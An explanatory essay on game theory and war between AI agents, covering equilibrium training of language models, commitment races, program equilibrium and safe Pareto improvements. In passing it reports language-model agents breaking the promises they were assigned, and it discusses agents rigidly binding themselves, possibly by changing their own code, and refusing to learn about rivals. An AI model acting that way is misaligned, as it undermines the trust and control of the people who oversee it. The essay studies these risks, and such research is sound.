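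The training games gave each player two or three actions. On new games with five actions per player, the original model found a near-equilibrium 2 per cent of the time, counting the best of four attempts. By the same measure, the version trained on answers succeeded 61 per cent of the time and the version trained on exploitability 37 per cent, though the latter's rate ranged from 14 to 58 per cent between training runs. On the first attempt alone, the two trained versions succeeded 33 and 21 per cent of the time.

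Training agents on an exploitability score wouldn't eliminate empty threats in a crisis. In Osborne's entry game, exploitability is zero even when the challenger stays out only because of an empty threat to fight. To penalise the threat, a developer would have to score play in every subgame, including the one that follows entry. The researchers haven't yet tried sequential games.

Language models can also adapt during a game, without further training, by using the record of earlier moves. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, proved that under certain conditions such agents come close to a Nash equilibrium in an infinitely repeated game. Each agent keeps a list of strategies its opponent might be using and updates their probabilities after every round. It then draws a strategy at random according to those probabilities and plays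 a best reply to it.

An agent loses some payoff by acting on a single draw. With payoffs between 0 and 1, the loss is at most the probability that two independent draws would differ. If the agent assigns 90 per cent probability to one strategy and 10 per cent to another, the maximum loss is 1 − 0.9² − 0.1² = 0.18. The loss shrinks to zero if the list includes the opponent's true strategy and play eventually rules out every alternative that would call for a different response.

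Kang's proof covers only the path that play takes. Agents can remain wrong forever about what would have followed a move that nobody made. A could keep believing that B would fight over 65, and never make the demand that would prove otherwise. So learning during a game can leave an empty threat in place, just as training can. An infinitely repeated game also has no last round from which to reason backward.

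A reward for reaching agreement can create the opposite problem, an agent that gives in too easily. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, trained two sizes of Qwen3 to haggle over a price. Imitating example negotiations roughly doubled the models' share of the gains from trade but led to fewer deals. Reinforcement learning then brought back the deals but reduced that share. The researchers blame a reward that didn't distinguish between sensibly walking away and accepting a bad deal.

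### Expecting textbook opponents

Alignment training, which teaches a model to give responses that people approve of, can also change how it predicts others will act. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) compared 120 pairs of models, each made up of a base model, trained only to continue text, and a version with alignment training. They measured how well each model's probabilities for the next decision matched what people had done.

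In games with several rounds, including bargaining and repeated prisoner's dilemmas, the base model predicted people's choices better than the aligned model in 213 of 235 comparisons. In games played only once, the aligned model did better in 57 of 71. Its predictions for these one-shot games also correlated more strongly with Nash equilibrium, at 0.41 on average compared with 0.28 for the base models. People's own choices in these games correlated with equilibrium at 0.62, so expecting equilibrium play helped the aligned model predict them.

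The change appeared even within a single bargaining game. Aligned models predicted the first round better in 61 of 93 comparisons, but base models predicted later rounds better in 82 of 86. Shapira and colleagues suggest that alignment training makes models expect the behaviour people endorse, overlooking retaliation and other reactions to earlier moves. The study tested only models whose developers publish their internal settings, and the models answered without reasoning first, so leading AI agents might predict people better.

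The experiment measured how the models predicted other players would act, not how the models themselves played, but backward induction depends on such predictions. An agent that expected others to play as the textbook predicts could cause a war by making the equilibrium demand to people who were determined to refuse it because of earlier disputes.

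## Whether commitments hold between rival AI agents

An agent known to refuse low offers can get a better deal from an opponent that predicts the refusal, but the opponent may have the same policy. In the one-period crisis, war is worth 50 to A and 25 to B. Suppose that A insists on 65 and B insists on 45. Their demands add up to 110, more than the 100 available, so they fight, although both would have done better with any division that gave A between 50 and 75.

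This can happen even if both sides choose sensibly. Suppose that each picks a high or a modest demand without seeing the other's choice, and that they share equally whatever neither has claimed. A's payoff comes first:

| | B insists on 35 | B insists on 45 |
|---|---|---|
| A insists on 55 | 60, 40 | 55, 45 |
| A insists on 65 | 65, 35 | 50, 25 |

A does better with the high demand if it thinks B is more likely than not to be modest, and B does better with it if it thinks the chance that A will be modest is above two in three. If both hold such beliefs, both make the high demand and war is certain, though each side has made the best choice given what it believed. War happens because each side wrongly expects the other to back down. It is not a Nash equilibrium here, because either side would gain by backing down alone.

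In the original crisis, backward induction prevents this war because B sees A's demand before answering. When both sides fix their answers in advance, neither has a last move to reason back from.

### Racing to commit

If A could commit to demanding 65 before B chose, and B could see this, B would accept 35 rather than get 25 by fighting. If B instead committed first to demanding 45, A would accept 55. Each side gets 10 more by committing first than by letting the other do so, so each has a reason to commit quickly. The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo calls this a commitment race.

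Kokotajlo thinks agents are prone to these races if they judge actions only by their consequences. Such an agent will threaten anyone it expects to give in, and will give in to any threat it believes. Committing itself early protects it from other agents' threats and lets it gain from its own.

"Early" here means before an agent has worked out what its rival will do, rather than first in clock time. Once A has worked out that B will insist on 45 whatever happens, A's best reply is to settle for 55. Thinking carefully about B can therefore leave A with less, so A has a reason to commit before it does that thinking, when it knows least about which demands are dangerous. People can rarely bind themselves this firmly, but an AI agent might be able to by changing its own code.

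Even agents that want only to be treated fairly can clash. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullying but define it by different theories of fair bargaining. In the one-period crisis, A might think the two sides should split the 25 that peace saves equally, which gives A 62.5 and B 37.5. B might think each side should get its chance of winning the war, which gives A 60 and B 40. If both refuse to take less than their fair share, they fight over a difference of 2.5.

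Yudkowsky replies that sane agents would not reward an opponent for committing first. They would refuse unfair demands just often enough that the opponent could not expect to gain by making them, however early it committed.

This works well against an opponent that is trying to exploit B, since such an opponent would lower its demand. But if A sincerely believes 62.5 is fair, it may keep demanding it. If B thinks 60 is fair, B then has to refuse just over 20 per cent of the time, and each refusal means war. The risk of war grows with the disagreement. If B thinks A deserves only 55 and A demands 65, B has to refuse more than two times in three.

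Kokotajlo accepts that truly rational agents would probably handle these situations well, but he is less confident about the AI systems that people will build. Training that rewards each action separately, as in the experiments by Bell and colleagues, could produce agents that give in to whoever commits first.

### Updateless agents with different priors

An updateless agent can follow the policy it would have chosen earlier, even if it made no commitment at the time. The researcher Martín Soto argues that two such agents can clash if they began with different beliefs, even though they might seem to have no need to race to commit first.

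An updateless agent uses its prior to decide which later discoveries should affect its actions. Suppose A is choosing between a flexible policy, which settles for 55 if A finds that B insists on 45, and a rigid policy, which insists on 65 whatever A finds. A thinks B may be adaptable, in which case B will read A's policy and choose its best response. Otherwise, B will insist on 45 whatever A's policy is.

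The flexible policy gives A 55 whether or not B is adaptable, because an adaptable B would see that it could safely insist on 45. The rigid policy gives A 65 if B is adaptable and 50 if it isn't. Rigidity is therefore better for A on average if A thinks the chance that B is adaptable is above one in three. By the same calculation, B should be rigid if it thinks the chance that A is adaptable is above one in two.

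If both priors are above these thresholds, both agents adopt rigid policies and go to war. They fight even if each learns the other's policy in time to avoid war, because each has already decided not to respond to that information. An agent that chose move by move would take 55 on discovering that B was rigid. Policy-level reasoning can therefore cause a war here, although it can prevent the one in the two-period crisis.

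For two policies to fit together, either each agent has to predict the other accurately and act on that prediction, or both have to start from beliefs that lead them to compatible demands. Yudkowsky's method also requires the opponent to adjust its demands to the agent's policy. Soto points out that the opponent can use the same method on the agent. If A thinks 37.5 is a fair share for B, it can accept B's claim to 40 slightly less than five times in six, so that B gains nothing by holding to its own standard. Each side is then trying to make the other adjust, and neither has a reason to do so.

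More intelligence may not solve this problem. Soto compares it to Go, where beating a human is a fixed task that gets easier as a program improves, but beating a copy of itself does not get easier. Better agents would find more reliable ways to cooperate, but also cleverer ways to get a little more for themselves. Soto doesn't claim that war is likely. Agents may notice that most thinking about their opponents is safe, and priors that lead to a clash may be rare.

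### Programs that read each other

The agents might avoid a clash if each could make its commitment depend on the other's. People do this with contracts, and *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives the example of shops that promise to match their competitors' prices. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) worked out how computer programs could do it. Each player submits a program to act for it, and each program can read the others' source code before acting.

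In a prisoner's dilemma played once, both players can submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. The programs match, so both cooperate. A player who submitted anything else would face defection and get no more than the payoff for mutual defection. Tennenholtz calls a set of programs a program equilibrium if no player gains by switching alone.

The same device can solve the commitment problem in the two-period crisis, where A attacks because B will later offer only 10. Suppose both sides submit this program:

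*If the other program is identical to this one, keep the peace, with B giving A 100 in the first period and 55 in the second. Otherwise, fight now.*

Peace gives A 155 and B 45. A would get 150 by submitting a different program, and B would get 25. Neither gains by switching, so the deal they could not trust each other to keep is now an equilibrium. But the program has to stay in control of B through the second period. If B's government could replace it after the first period, A would again expect 10.

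Tennenholtz proves that programs can support any outcome that gives each player at least as much as the others could hold it down to. In the one-period crisis, this includes every division that gives A at least 50 and B at least 25. A pair of programs that divides the prize 65 to 35 is an equilibrium, and so is a pair that divides it 55 to 45. If A submits its program from the first pair and B submits its program from the second, the texts don't match and they fight. Program equilibrium therefore makes a deal enforceable once both sides have chosen it, but the two sides still have to choose the same one.

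Comparing texts is also fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that two programs of this kind will defect against each other if one is written in C++ and the other in Python. Later researchers designed programs that respond to what an opponent would do rather than to how its code is written.

One program design cooperates only if it can prove, within a set length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two copies of this program will cooperate if they can search for long enough proofs, even though each copy's choice depends on the other's. If a proof of mutual cooperation exists, both programs will find it and cooperate, which makes the proof's conclusion true. When a system can prove that a statement is true if it is provable, as it can here, Löb's theorem in logic implies that the system can prove the statement itself.

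Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, study programs that simulate their opponents instead. A simple version cooperates outright with a small probability, say 5 per cent, and otherwise simulates the opponent's play against it and copies the result. When two such programs play each other, each simulates the other simulating it, but the chain ends after about 20 steps on average and always ends in cooperation. With three players, a simulation that doesn't cooperate outright has to simulate two opponents, so each simulation starts 1.9 new ones on average and the computation can grow without limit.

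The proof-based design doesn't suit a large language model, because nobody can yet prove from its weights how it will behave. Cooper and colleagues point out that simulation can work against programs that are hard to interpret. But an agent has to be able to run its opponent. In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), language models instead read an opponent's code and infer what it will do. This is more practical than formal proof, but the models can make mistakes, and misreading a conditional threat could start the war that the threat was meant to prevent.

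Real opponents would usually know even less about each other. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, call full transparency a strong assumption, since an agent may be able to query a rival model without seeing its weights. They gave each program only a belief about which program it faced. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, more accurate information increased both the cooperation that an equilibrium could support and the cooperation that emerged when successful programs spread through a population.

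### Commitments made over time

Tennenholtz's players submit their programs simultaneously, while agents in Anthony DiGiovanni's June 2026 model for the Center on Long-Term Risk commit step by step. Before bargaining begins, an agent can restrict its future program, for example by ruling out any share below 50 per cent, and decide the rest later. It can spend time thinking or developing better ways to bind itself. It can also open or close channels through which it would learn about the other side's commitments.

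In a commitment race, an agent might protect itself by refusing to observe its rival's commitments. Suppose that B wants to adopt a sophisticated program but can't yet prove that it has done so. Meanwhile, A might commit to a high demand, hoping that B will see this and give way. If B shows that it isn't looking, A has less reason to commit. But A can also refuse to look, and the two sides may then commit to incompatible demands.

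Bargaining starts once each agent knows which program the other has chosen. If their demands are compatible, they divide the resource. If not, each follows its policy for a breakdown, which may mean war. DiGiovanni assumes that every commitment is fully credible and that neither side has private information, so the model leaves out both of Fearon's main causes of war. War can still happen because the model doesn't assume that the agents reach a Nash equilibrium.

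DiGiovanni justified that choice in a later post, *Taboo “equilibrium”*, which examines three ways B might try to avoid a clash.

B could read A's program before choosing its own. But A can expect B to adapt to what it reads, so A has a reason to include a clause that demands more if B looks first. Suppose B expects this clause to demand 74. Looking then guarantees B 26. If B instead commits to demanding 40 without looking, it gets 40 if A's program accepts and 25 if it doesn't. Committing without looking is better on average if B thinks the chance of acceptance is above one in 15. B might therefore accept a very high risk of war to avoid being the side that looked.

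B could also write a program that begins by demanding 45 and asks for less if 45 would clash with A's demand. But A's program can check for this flexibility and demand more when it finds it, so B again has a reason to be rigid.

Finally, B could rely on A to reason the same way, and so might expect that if it acts with moderation, A will too. DiGiovanni replies that two agents can accept the same decision theory and still describe the problem differently or attend to different evidence. Even copies of one model would face this difficulty if rival governments gave them different information and instructions.

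This doesn't mean that a clash is inevitable, or that risking one is always rational. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases and objects mainly to overconfident arguments for that conclusion. The case against assuming equilibrium is only that each side may have a reason to avoid finding out what the other will do.

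Experience might give the agents accurate beliefs anyway, as in Kang's proof about infinitely repeated games. DiGiovanni doubts that this helps much in a serious crisis, because an opponent's past choices may come from disputes with lower stakes, and the opponent will have changed its own beliefs since then. Agents that bargain every day over small sums could plausibly learn to coordinate, but agents that meet in a nuclear crisis would have almost no relevant history and might get no chance to learn from a first mistake.

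### Which causes of war shrink

Clifton separates the conflicts that can happen in equilibrium, where each side knows the other's strategy, from those that happen because at least one side has misjudged it. The ability to make binding commitments and disclose private information affects them differently:

| Cause of war | Possible in equilibrium? | Effect of better commitment and disclosure |
|---|---|---|
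| A side hides its strength or its costs | Yes | Shrinks |
| A side can't bind itself to a peaceful deal | Yes | Shrinks |
| The sides can't divide the prize or draw lots for it | Yes | Shrinks |
| Both sides settle into a bad equilibrium when a better one exists | Yes | Still possible, but Clifton thinks it unlikely |
| The sides make incompatible commitments | No | Remains, and may grow |
| A side fears that opponents will punish it for cooperating | No | Still possible, but Clifton thinks it implausible |

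The first three rows contain Fearon's explanations. If both sides could prove how strong their armies were, for example, a weak side could no longer pass for a strong one, and the two could always find a division they preferred to war. An agent with a secret weapon might not want to reveal everything, but Clifton suggests the two sides could let copies of themselves inspect each other and report back only what a deal requires. An agent could also disclose its strength on condition that the other first agreed not to exploit the information.

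AI agents may not have these abilities when they first need them. Clifton thinks early systems might be able to start destructive conflicts before they can inspect each other or design more transparent successors. Building such successors could also take time that a rival would use to get ahead. And some agents may be so complex that others can learn how willing they are to fight only by running resource-intensive simulations of them.

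Unlike the other problems, incompatible commitments don't depend on secrecy or distrust. A can prove that it will fight for 65, and B that it will fight for 45, but proving this doesn't prevent the war. Agents that can't bind themselves firmly can still back down. Clifton therefore warns that a greater ability to make commitments could increase the risk of this kind of conflict while reducing the risk of other kinds. A partial improvement could also make the older problems worse by encouraging agents to commit to more threats.

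An agent may behave as if it had made a rigid commitment without ever choosing to make one. Clifton describes an unforgiving agent that would rather punish its opponent forever than accept less than its preferred settlement. Training could produce a similar disposition, since a willingness to fight over low offers can survive if such offers rarely arise.

### Bargaining over what happens after a clash

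A and B could agree in advance on a less destructive alternative to war in case their demands clash. In 2022, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed a general method called a safe Pareto improvement, which changes how agents bargain so that every side is at least as well off as before, whatever strategies they would otherwise have used.

*Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* illustrates this with two parties that agree to hold a lottery over territory, with the same odds as the war they would otherwise fight. In the one-period crisis, such a lottery is worth 60 to A and 40 to B, while war is worth 50 and 25. A can still insist on 65 and B on 45, so they don't have to agree on what is fair.

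The lottery creates a new problem if the agents anticipate it. It changes the payoffs for war in the table of high and modest demands to 60 and 40. A then does better by demanding 65 whatever B does, and B does better by demanding 45 whatever A does, so both will always make high demands. This does no harm if both have agreed to the lottery, but an A that has become used to demanding 65 may meet a B that hasn't agreed to it, and then they fight a real war.

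For this reason, an agent has to make the demands it would have made without the safety net. *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) considers two versions of this condition. The weaker version requires the agent to demand what it would if its opponent refused to take part, and the stronger version requires it to demand what it would if it knew beforehand that its opponent would refuse. An agent that always demands 60 per cent, but would have demanded 50 if it had known there would be no safety net, meets only the weaker version. Researchers haven't settled which version opponents would require.

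The agents also have to choose the same improvement. A might insist on a lottery that gives it a 65 per cent chance of winning and B on one that gives A only 55 per cent, which recreates the original dispute. DiGiovanni and colleagues showed in 2024 that, under certain assumptions, agents would each prefer a form of renegotiation that leaves both at least as well off as if they had accepted the other's demand in full. Here, A would get at least 55 per cent of the prize's value and B at least 35 per cent. At most 10 per cent would be wasted, compared with the 25 per cent that a war would destroy.

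That result assumes that the agents commit independently and can verify how each other's programs would have responded to different programs. Each agent must also believe that opponents who refuse to take part won't bargain harder against agents that take part. DiGiovanni regards all three assumptions as open problems.

A surrogate goal might need less verification. This is an extra goal that a developer gives an AI agent and that is harmless to everyone else, such as preventing anyone from simulating clouds. The agent responds to threats against this goal exactly as it would to threats against what its owner really cares about. If simulating clouds takes the opponent slightly fewer resources than real violence, the opponent will threaten to do that instead. If the threat fails and the opponent carries it out, the only result is some wasted computing power.

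Developers could accidentally prevent an AI system from adopting a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni gives the example of a system trained never to change its values without human approval. This is a sensible safety rule, but if a war had killed the people who could give approval, the system could not adopt a surrogate goal. Surrogate goals may also work only if agents adopt them before making any other bargaining commitments, and a commitment race pushes agents to make those other commitments first.

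DiGiovanni thinks advanced agents will probably use safe Pareto improvements without prompting, but that this isn't likely enough for developers to rely on. In April 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk found that current models were mostly poor at reasoning about these improvements, even when given substantial background material. Today's language-model agents also lack the binding commitments the method requires, and in experiments they often broke the promises they were assigned. A developer would therefore have to enforce the lottery through software the model could not override.
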